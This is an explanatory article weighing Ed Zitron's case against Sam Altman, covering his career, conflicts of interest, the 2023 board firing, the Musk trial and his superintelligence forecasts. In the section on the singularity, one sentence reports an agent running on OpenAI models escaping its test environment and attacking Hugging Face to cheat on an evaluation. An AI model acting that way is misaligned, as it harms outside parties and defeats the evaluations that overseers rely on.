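# Ed Zitron's criticism of Sam Altman

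## Zitron's case against Altman

Ed Zitron is a newsletter writer and podcaster who works in public relations. Since 2023 he has argued that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is a dishonest salesman whose promises sustain a business that cannot cover its costs. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the current boom in artificial intelligence. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts one by one in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu thinks Zitron is wrong about nearly everything, but calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen.

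### Two careers

Zitron runs a public relations firm, writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, which has a paid tier, and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. He admits he is not an engineer, but claims he can recognize sales talk after years of working among people who, as he puts it, "make shit up". His larger theory of the technology industry, the Rot Economy, is that companies sacrifice useful products for growth and are run by managers who no longer build anything themselves.

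Altman dropped out of Stanford and in 2005 co-founded Loopt, a social network based on its users' locations. Loopt was in the first batch of startups at Y Combinator, a firm that backs and advises very young companies. Loopt raised more than $30 million but never caught on, and in 2012 Green Dot, a prepaid card company, bought it for $43.4 million. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, made Altman its president in 2014. Altman helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 he left Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and took him back within days. His wealth comes mainly from investing in other people's companies. Fortune put his net worth at $3.3 billion in August 2026, without any equity in OpenAI.

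Zitron uses the word "lie" freely, and the dispute is hard to follow without some distinctions that he tends to skip. Suppose a chief executive tells investors that his company takes in a million dollars a day. If the real figure is half that, he has made a false statement, a claim untrue when he made it. If the company took in a million dollars on one exceptional Tuesday, and the investors go home thinking every day looks like that, he has made a misleading statement: true on one reading, but it leaves a wrong impression. If he says the company will take in a million a day by next summer and it doesn't, he has made a failed forecast. None of these is yet a lie. For that, the speaker has to believe that what he is saying is untrue, and outsiders can usually only infer belief from documents or from what he was telling other people at the time. (A forecast can be a lie as well, if the forecaster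 doesn't believe it.)

Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI. In December 2023 Gary Marcus, an AI expert and longtime skeptic of AI hype, called this "only half the truth", saying that Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator, which owned a stake in OpenAI. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology site Daring Fireball, quotes the passage. If Marcus had the holdings right, Altman's statement was misleading, but whether it was a lie depends on what Altman had in mind when he made it.

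### The argument of "Silicon Valley's False Prophet"

Zitron made his fullest case against Altman in *Silicon Valley's False Prophet* in June 2024. He starts with a long Bloomberg profile by Ellen Huet, full of praise from Altman's acquaintances, one of whom called him "the Michael Jordan of listening". Zitron says he looked through the praise for a single story in which Altman solved a hard problem or built something that worked, and found none. Loopt had failed to gain traction, and its employees had twice tried to get Altman fired. (The Wall Street Journal had reported that senior staff complained to the board of "deceptive and chaotic behavior".) Zitron credits the scientists for OpenAI's models. A month earlier, in the podcast episode *The Cult of Failing Upwards* (Zitron, 2024), he had described Altman as a figurehead and fundraiser who talked real engineers into doing the work.

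Zitron argues that Altman came to run the most closely watched company in the industry by pleasing people who could help him, above all Graham. Graham met Altman when Altman was nineteen, and later wrote that you could parachute him onto an island full of cannibals and come back in five years to find him king. Graham also let Altman in on good deals. Huet reports that early on, Graham had the chance to buy 4% of the payments company Stripe for $30,000, and he split it with Altman. Altman's $15,000 became one of the best investments he ever made. In Zitron's telling, Altman got rich from startups that powerful friends showed him, not ones he found himself. The successful ones made him look like a kingmaker, and that reputation brought him more deals.

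Zitron's next argument concerns conflicts of interest. After selling Loopt, Altman started a venture fund, Hydrazine Capital, with $5 million of his own and backing from the investor Peter Thiel. Hydrazine put 75% of its money into Y Combinator companies, including Reddit and Instacart. It kept investing in Y Combinator companies after Altman became the firm's president, at a time when, according to the Wall Street Journal, the firm barred its other partners from managing their own funds. By 2024, the Journal counted holdings in more than 400 companies, worth nearly $3 billion and partly bought with money borrowed from JPMorgan Chase. Fortune reported that the Reddit stake alone was worth over $1 billion by that October.

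Several of these companies then did business with OpenAI. Altman invested $375 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, in 2021, and chaired its board. In 2024 OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion's generators, which did not yet work. OpenAI also made deals with Reddit and with Humane, a company 15% owned by Altman that made a $700 talking lapel pin. OpenAI told the Journal that it had a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a new independent audit committee, but gave no details of the policy.

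This is the strongest part of the essay because it relies on financial stakes and sums that reporters had uncovered, and hardly at all on Zitron's reading of Altman's character. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than he suggests. Someone on both sides of a deal has a motive to favor himself, and OpenAI's board had good reason to watch Altman. Zitron does not show that OpenAI overpaid for anything, or that Altman hid a stake from the people approving the deal.

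Zitron's complaint that reporters repeat whatever Altman tells them is weaker. He says they should have laughed when Altman spoke of raising $7 trillion to make chips, a sum he compares to the combined output of Germany and France, but they discussed the plan soberly. The complaint has some merit for stage interviews, where Zitron wants interviewers to ask Altman exactly how one gets from today's chatbots to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) and not let him waffle. But nearly every damaging fact in "False Prophet" comes from Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post, so Zitron relies heavily on the press he criticizes.

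Zitron thinks the technology industry may have run out of markets that can grow at the old pace. In his view, the investors and executives who run it have lost touch with how people build software, so they can't tell when a salesman is overselling, and Altman gave them something new to believe in. When it fails, Zitron expects Altman to blame the market and stay a billionaire, while workers and small startups suffer the consequences.

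Two of the reporters he relied on came on his podcast that June. Tom Dotan of the Wall Street Journal discussed Altman's investments in Zitron's episode *The Talented Mr. Altman*, which the show billed as the story of a man who had "never run a successful company". Huet was the guest on Zitron's *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley* (2024). When Zitron asked how this "completely non technical, semi non technical guy" had risen so far, she said the description was perhaps not the fairest, because Altman had trained as an engineer and was by all accounts very smart. She said his dealmaking set him apart, and that one of her sources had described his superpower as working out who was in charge and then charming them into helping. Huet added that this was quite a good skill for building a very big company, and that OpenAI had plainly been a commercial success so far.

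That is a serious correction, and Zitron partly concedes it in his own essay, where he calls Altman "excellent at spotting market opportunities". Spotting opportunities, raising money and recruiting people who can do the science are a large part of a chief executive's job. Altman has come to present the trait he is criticized for as a strength. He told an audience in 2026 that he used to make fun of founders who had ideas but no technical skill, and that he now wants to fund people who understand their users and "can't code at all", as Axios reported in *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026).

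### The voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson

A month before "False Prophet", Zitron had written a shorter, angrier piece about one episode. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, and Altman posted one word, "her", the title of a film in which Scarlett Johansson voices an AI. One of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, sounded to many people like Johansson. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told The Verge that the company had not meant it to. OpenAI then withdrew the voice, and Johansson said in a statement that the company had asked to use her voice the previous September, that she had declined, and that it had approached her again two days before the launch. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast the actor behind Sky before contacting Johansson.

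In *Sam Altman Is Full Of Shit*, Zitron considers whether the likeness was a coincidence or whether OpenAI copied Johansson and then tried to sign her up to remove the legal risk. He finds copying far more plausible and concludes that OpenAI "lied to the media multiple times".

The record he lays out supports less than that. OpenAI told reporters that it had been "in conversations" with Johansson's representatives but left out that she had turned it down and hired lawyers, which was misleading. Murati's denial was false only if OpenAI had set out to get a voice like Johansson's. Altman's reply is some evidence that it hadn't, because a company that had already cast its actor was not looking for a substitute after a refusal. But OpenAI could still have picked that actor for the resemblance, and the "her" post suggests that Altman at least enjoyed it. Zitron had no document or witness to show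 what anyone intended, and he needed one to justify the word "lied".

The more durable part of the essay is Zitron's proposed rule that journalists give OpenAI no credit for what it says it will do until it has done it. One can accept this rule whatever one believes about Altman's honesty.

### Two other views of Altman

Altman's defenders think the same career shows a leader who delivers. The day after the board fired him, Fortune (2023) likened him to Steve Jobs, whom Apple pushed out in 1985 and later took back, and predicted a second act. (Zitron also opens "False Prophet" with Jobs, but to argue that the industry has craved a messiah since Jobs died.) Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, who helped broker Altman's return, told Fortune (2025) that he fought for Altman because Altman was focused on OpenAI and not on himself. Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, an interview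 with Altman by the firm's current head, credits him and his team with "monumental leaps forward in machine learning". Neither Chesky nor Y Combinator is neutral, since Chesky has been Altman's friend for more than a decade and Y Combinator owns part of OpenAI. But the defenders' best evidence is that OpenAI exists and an enormous number of people use its products, which doesn't depend on their word.

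Other critics share Zitron's distrust of Altman but believe the technology is powerful, which makes them worry more. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. A member of OpenAI's board told them that he is "unconstrained by truth". Marantz said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they compared Altman to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, because Altman constantly makes the comparison himself. In Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), Gruber reads their article as based on the premise that this kind of AI demands leaders of extraordinary integrity, and he doubts that Altman is one. He calls OpenAI's technology "undeniably real" but is suspicious of its finances, and thinks the apt comparison may turn out to be Enron, a real energy company that told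 investors a sham story. Marcus is closer to Zitron, and observes in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that Altman tends to resort to hype when he is in trouble.

In "False Prophet", Zitron responded to a recent open letter in which employees of several AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about advanced AI. He wrote that they were afraid of a computer coming alive and killing them, when they should fear Altman, "the non-technical manipulator getting rich".

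The advice depends on Zitron's view of the technology. He held that a language model could never become what Altman promised, because it is "based on mathematics" and nothing like a human mind. That doesn't follow, because what a program is made of doesn't determine what it can do. An aircraft is nothing like a bird, yet it flies. In the same year he argued that the rate at which models invent facts was about as low as it would ever get, which would have capped their performance at 2024 levels. Luu finds both the forecast and the reasoning behind it wrong. If the technology is powerful, a manipulator in charge of it is more dangerous, so the fear of powerful AI and the fear of a manipulative leader add to each other. It is also a little awkward for Zitron that some of his strongest witnesses against Altman come from the safety camp: Helen Toner, who sat on the board that fired Altman, and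 Jan Leike, who resigned as co-head of OpenAI's team on long-term risks.

### Two claims that can be checked

Zitron has said repeatedly that Y Combinator fired Altman. He wrote in the May 2024 essay that Graham "personally flew into San Francisco" to do it. The Washington Post had already reported as much during the turmoil at OpenAI in November 2023, and Al-Sibai repeated the story in Futurism in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*.

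Graham denies it. In a 2024 public statement, he wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Graham's wife and Y Combinator co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman that if he was going to work full time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator. Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote.

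Farrow and Marantz, however, drew on several Y Combinator founders and partners and on material from the time to report that partners had complained to Graham about Altman by 2018. They wrote that Graham said privately that Altman was removed because of mistrust, and that he once told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham again denied this. He said that after Altman had resigned, one partner told him some partners had been unhappy. Altman had told him they were all happy, so Graham said Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham also told The New Yorker that he had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", which is an odd phrase to use if he was content either way. Gruber points out on Daring Fireball that Graham has corrected the story of the departure many times without ever saying that Altman is honest. Graham also has money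 at stake. Gruber reports, from a single unnamed source, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation that spring.

In all the accounts, Y Combinator's founders pressed Altman to give up the presidency, and he did. "Fired" goes further than that, and Graham, who supposedly fired him, rejects it. Zitron should have written that Altman left under pressure, for disputed reasons. If Graham is right, Zitron's statement was false, but it was hardly a lie, since he was relying on a major newspaper. Zitron is more careful on this point in "False Prophet" than in his other pieces, quoting the Post on Altman's absenteeism without saying that Graham fired him.

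His claim about ChatGPT's growth has fared worse. In June 2024 he wrote that growth was stalling, citing the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who had noticed that OpenAI was still giving the figure of 100 million users, the same as in November 2023. This is weak evidence, because companies often keep quoting an old figure until they have a better one. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. The two counts may not cover quite the same products, but the difference is twelvefold, so any stall was brief. Zitron also argued in that passage that ChatGPT cost far more to run than it brought in. Growth in users does not refute this, because if a company loses money on each user, adding users increases its losses.

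### Why write about one man?

Luu says Zitron habitually turns the history of a company into a story of heroes and villains, an objection that would hold even if Zitron had every fact right. His example is Zitron's account of Google's search engine, in which a good engineer, Ben Gomes, built it up and a bad manager, Prabhakar Raghavan, ruined it. When Luu worked at Google in 2013, a search engineer told him that advertisements would come to look more and more like search results, through a long series of small tests that each made money and that nobody could easily fight. This happened, and Luu thinks it would have happened whoever was in charge. The same objection could apply to Zitron's case against Altman, because investors short of things to invest in and rivals afraid of falling behind might have produced much the same boom under somebody else.

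Zitron could reply that "False Prophet" is partly about those forces, since he calls Altman a monster that Silicon Valley created by rewarding people who don't build. At the end of "The Cult of Failing Upwards", he also explains why he names people. Managers are good at escaping blame, and "the bad guys keep winning" because hardly anyone points at them. This is a fair argument for holding individuals accountable, but it doesn't show that they caused the problem, and Luu is more convincing about causes. Zitron confuses accountability with causation when he writes that Altman himself inflated the AI bubble.

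Kate Aronoff of The New Republic objects on different grounds. After Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology, commentators discussed his morals. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that this suits the heads of technology companies, because people discussing a chief executive's character are not discussing how to regulate his company. Zitron could reply that he wants Altman to get less public attention, since he has been telling reporters to stop listening to Altman since 2024. He could add that character bears on regulation, because a company's unreliable word is a reason for outside inspection.

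But he doesn't draw that conclusion in "False Prophet". After some four thousand words on Altman's failings, he hopes that venture capitalists will learn to back companies that profit from useful products. In "The Cult of Failing Upwards" he proposes "sunlight" as the remedy, meaning that you tell your friends these men's names, and he admits that he can't say it will change much.

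## Why the board fired Altman and how he returned

OpenAI's board could fire Altman without asking investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. Most of the directors were independent and held no equity. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Microsoft, which had committed $10 billion in January 2023, had no seat on the board.

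### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder and Altman's closest ally, as chairman.

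They gave no examples. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he never got an explanation and put the affair down to jealousy or poor communication. He called it "amateur city, as far as I'm concerned", according to The American Bazaar. Over the weekend the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, but didn't give the reason. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, argued that the board's silence had made Altman the hero of the story. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

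By Monday Microsoft had offered both men jobs. Hundreds of employees, and eventually nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back, and Microsoft was prepared to hire them too. Sutskever apologized that morning and signed the letter. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for being "ready to welcome all of us" and said the company had not lost a single employee.

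### How Zitron's account changed

Zitron's first account of the affair, a late 2023 essay for Scientific American, barely accuses Altman of anything. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* is about money. Zitron argues that the nonprofit was supposed to protect OpenAI from the Rot Economy but gave way the first time rich people objected to a decision. He likens the board's collapse to Vichy France and blames "a conspiracy of extremely rich people who didn't like its personnel decisions", naming only the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla.

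The essay also explains why OpenAI couldn't easily defy Microsoft. OpenAI was on course to take in more than $1 billion in 2023 but was not clearly profitable, which Zitron thought was probably because large language models need so much computing power. Microsoft supplied that power, and had paid only a fraction of its $10 billion investment, in installments and mostly as credits for its own cloud services. Zitron saw the new directors as "Rot Economy capitalists" who had replaced idealists, and he expected Nadella to directly influence everything OpenAI did, with or without a vote. He concluded that the nonprofit's board now answered to Altman, and Altman to the financial interests that had reinstated him. He thought Altman shared their outlook, since Altman had been seeking Middle Eastern money for a chip company.

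Zitron wrote that "we don't actually know why Altman was fired", except that it was a conflict between OpenAI's for-profit and nonprofit sides. He had no evidence for that claim. He mentioned the board's stated reason, a lack of "consistent candor", but didn't treat it as an explanation.

In his June 2024 essay "Silicon Valley's False Prophet", Zitron now treated the firing as proof that Altman deceives people. He accepted the account of it that Toner had given publicly a few weeks before. He also no longer described Altman as serving the financiers. Instead, he wrote that Altman had appointed the new board himself and filled it with people whose companies he had invested in. One of Zitron's two examples is D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman.

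The two accounts are compatible, because investors can rescue a dishonest executive if they don't mind the dishonesty. But each needs its own evidence.

### Did Altman mislead the board?

On May 28, 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Some of her examples are stronger than others. The best known is that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which Zitron repeats as a sign of how severe the deceit was. But OpenAI had planned ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been using the underlying model for months. Nobody expected the launch to matter, so failing to mention it to the board was poor reporting but hardly a lie.

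Her other examples are more serious. She said Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI has said that this was a temporary legal arrangement and that he had no personal stake. She also said he gave the board inaccurate information, on several occasions, about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever later testified that he too had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point favored asking her to leave. Altman may therefore have had a reasonable case for removing her, but that doesn't rebut the charge that he lied in making it. In March 2024 he apologized for not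 handling a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

According to Gizmodo, Toner also said that in October 2023 two executives showed the board screenshots of what they called Altman's lying and manipulation, and told the directors he would not change. She acknowledged that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, but said there were so many that the directors had stopped believing him.

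In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. They faulted the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

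OpenAI's new board took this as grounds for full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board, but the published findings support him less strongly. The lawyers concluded that the November statement accurately gave the old board's reasons, so the four directors did act because they thought Altman was not candid. The summary leaves open whether they were right. "Did not mandate" is also weak support for him, since a board may reasonably fire a chief executive it isn't obliged to fire. OpenAI never released the full report, as OODAloop (2024) noted, and Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

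Sutskever made the most detailed accusation in a 52-page memo he wrote for the independent directors in the autumn of 2023. He began it by saying that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". These details emerged from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

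The same deposition showed that some of the memo's sourcing was thin. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about sending a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever could easily have checked this by asking Kwon, but he never did, and he didn't know whether the model had gone to the safety board. He also repeated a story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which he had heard from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it didn't occur to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

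Sutskever also testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, so he had a financial incentive to be kinder to Altman.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for insiders. Several people involved in the firing testified at the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Murati's recorded testimony matters most because so much of the memo depended on her. She said Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behavior. Toner again said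 there had been "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. According to California Insider, he said "I was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted "the misunderstandings".

The verdict settles none of this because the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. On May 18, the nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

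A month before the trial, Farrow and Marantz had published their investigation in The New Yorker, based on the memos and interviews with more than a hundred people. They found many small incidents but no single decisive piece of evidence. Marantz told WNYC Studios that if the memos had contained one, everybody would have heard of it long ago. Some of the incidents were silly. Altman apparently told colleagues he had been a champion ping-pong player, and they then found he was one of the worst in the office. (Altman said it was probably a joke.) In a more telling episode, Altman accused Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, and Amodei's sister of working against him, and named another executive as his source. They called in the executive, who denied having said it. Altman then denied having made the accusation, according to someone who was there.

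Farrow and Marantz also reported a tense call after the firing in which, according to people on it, Altman said, "I can't change my personality." Altman told them he didn't recall saying this, but that he might have meant he tried to be "a unifying force". He attributed the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. A board member took the remark as a confession that Altman lied to people and didn't intend to stop. Zitron quotes the exchange in "The Hater's Guide to OpenAI", on Where's Your Ed At, and sides with the board member.

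Farrow doesn't go quite that far. He thinks Altman tells people what they want to hear, often believes it as he says it, and is probably sincere about avoiding conflict. If so, many of Altman's untrue statements weren't lies, although the distinction matters little to a board trying to find out what its company is doing. The evidence that Altman gave directors and executives inaccurate or contradictory information is strong, because it comes from people who worked closely with him, several of them under oath. Their accounts aren't fully independent, since Sutskever's memo drew on Murati's screenshots and the board drew on his memo. The evidence for any particular lie is much weaker. Zitron was right in June 2024 to treat the firing as evidence of a pattern, but he wrote as if Toner had proved the pattern.

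### Did money bring him back?

Microsoft certainly wanted Altman back. Nadella testified that he had feared the employees would "leave en masse", which would be bad for OpenAI "and obviously bad for Microsoft", and that he had to be the adult in the room. Altman also lobbied investors, telling them, in Farrow's account, that the board had fired him over something insubstantial. Microsoft's money made the employees' threat to quit credible, because people can leave much more easily when one of the richest companies in the world has offered to hire them.

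But the employees were the ones who threatened to quit, and they had their own reasons. The board had fired a successful leader and wouldn't tell them why. Many held equity that would lose much of its value if the company collapsed, so some were also protecting their own money, not that of Zitron's "extremely rich people". Outsiders can't say how much loyalty mattered compared with equity.

Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his equity and changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission. That answer is defensible at a charity founded to keep a dangerous technology safe, but it can't have won over many people whose jobs were at stake. Sutskever also recalled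 that within a day or two of the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and the talks soon ended. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". A board that had prepared its case and explained it might have survived Microsoft's displeasure.

Testimony about who picked the new directors was mixed. A lawyer for Musk told reporters that Nadella had confirmed vetting and approving them, according to California Insider. Nadella also testified that Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 candidates and that none of its favorites initially got a seat, The American Bazaar reported. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft had something like a veto but didn't get its own choices. That would be considerable influence for a company with no vote, but less than the control Zitron described.

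His prediction that Altman would take orders from his rescuers has aged badly. By 2026 Microsoft executives were complaining to The New Yorker that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements", in a passage that Daring Fireball quotes. They were angry about a $50 billion deal with Amazon that they thought could conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights. (OpenAI says it does not.)

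Zitron was closer to the truth about the nonprofit. After a restructuring in 2025, it kept the formal power to appoint the company's directors but held only about a quarter of the equity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer countered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. But the value of the stake doesn't show that the nonprofit's directors could remove a chief executive they didn't trust. When they tried in November 2023, he was back in less than a week.

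### What the witnesses think of AI

Many of the people who testified or spoke against Altman reject Zitron's low opinion of the technology. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Amodei, who also kept critical notes on Altman, runs Anthropic. Both men now compete with OpenAI, so their statements about Altman should be treated with some caution. McCauley testified that she had doubted the board's control of the company just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Farrow began his reporting unconvinced that AI would transform much, and finished it more convinced.

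Zitron can still use what they say about Altman's honesty, because whether Altman told two colleagues opposite things doesn't depend on what a language model can do. Their case for firing him overnight is harder for Zitron to use. Marantz quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button", which is a reason to act quickly only if one expects AI to become dangerously powerful.

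## Altman's promises of superintelligence

Altman says he expects superintelligence soon, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that it might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)" and continued, as VentureBeat quoted him, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, took the estimate to mean that AI could outsmart people sooner than many expect. If "a few" means three, Altman was pointing to the end of 2032. About eight hundred days had passed by early December 2026.

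### What he has predicted, and by when

His blog posts from 2025 are more specific. In "Reflections", published in January, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. He thought the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. In June, he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". (The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and progress becomes extremely fast.) He said that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

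That September, Altman made a more testable prediction to the German newspaper Die Welt. According to Fortune (2025), he said that in "another couple of years" AI would plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans can't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence.

These predictions can be proved wrong, even with "may" and "likely" in them, but others are hard to prove wrong. "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp," for example, specifies no date or price. In July 2026 Altman told the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was unconvinced that the singularity had come. He pointed out that the models were still pursuing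 a task that people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains why this is hard to settle. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term "singularity", described an unmistakable break. Altman's singularity begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal, so he can count almost any new ability as a sign of it. In a 2025 interview with his brother Jack, Altman conceded that OpenAI might build a real superintelligence and find that "it doesn't change things as much as it sounds like it should". That is candid, but it also means he could announce superintelligence when nobody else had noticed a change.

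### Zitron's argument

A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, so in Zitron's view it "doesn't know what anything is". In the summer of 2024 he added that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and could do little more than it was already doing. If he is right on both points, nobody can build a superintelligence with this technology. He thinks Altman talks about superintelligence anyway to raise money and make himself look indispensable.

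Zitron criticizes Altman's promises of superintelligence at length in a mid-2025 essay on Where's Your Ed At. He examines an interview with Jack Altman in which Sam Altman predicted that AI would "discover new science" within five to ten years. Asked why, Altman said that OpenAI had "cracked reasoning in the models", that people compared its o3 model to a good PhD, and that he had heard from biologists that o3 had come up with a real idea. "That's the entire answer!" Zitron writes. Where Altman mentions scientists who were three times as productive with o3, Zitron inserts "citation needed". The objection is fair, because Altman repeated the claim in "The Gentle Singularity", again without naming a scientist or study.

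Zitron, who has trained hundreds of people to talk to the press, thinks executives talk like this because interviewers never ask them what they mean. He imagines a friend whose dog has died, and who says the dog underwent a "final distinction between their ideal and non-ideal state" involving an automatic mechanical device. He says anybody would ask whether a car had hit the dog, but business reporters nod and go on to the next question.

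By April 2026, Zitron was calling all of this a con. In "The Hater's Guide to OpenAI", also on Where's Your Ed At, he lists four elements. The first is uncertainty about what language models can do, which lets OpenAI sell them on what they might do. The second is an aura of genius around Altman, supported by "constant and vague threats of human destruction" that supposedly only he can prevent. The other two are nearly the same. People have come to accept that OpenAI must burn billions of dollars, and that endless losses are the price of innovation.

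The second element is the most original, but it conflicts with the dates of Altman's warnings. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI and long before it had anything to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (April 2026) quotes this line and a 2023 statement, signed by Altman and the heads of two rival laboratories, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman therefore didn't invent such warnings to sell ChatGPT, though he may have learned later that they impress investors.

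The warnings have also become a problem for OpenAI. Platformer cites a survey in which a majority of voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would mostly harm people. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in April 2026, Altman wrote that fear of AI was "justified", but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". That month OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on fear and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. So OpenAI's executives do see fear as a marketing issue, as Zitron suspects, but by then they wanted to reduce it.

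### The money promised for this future

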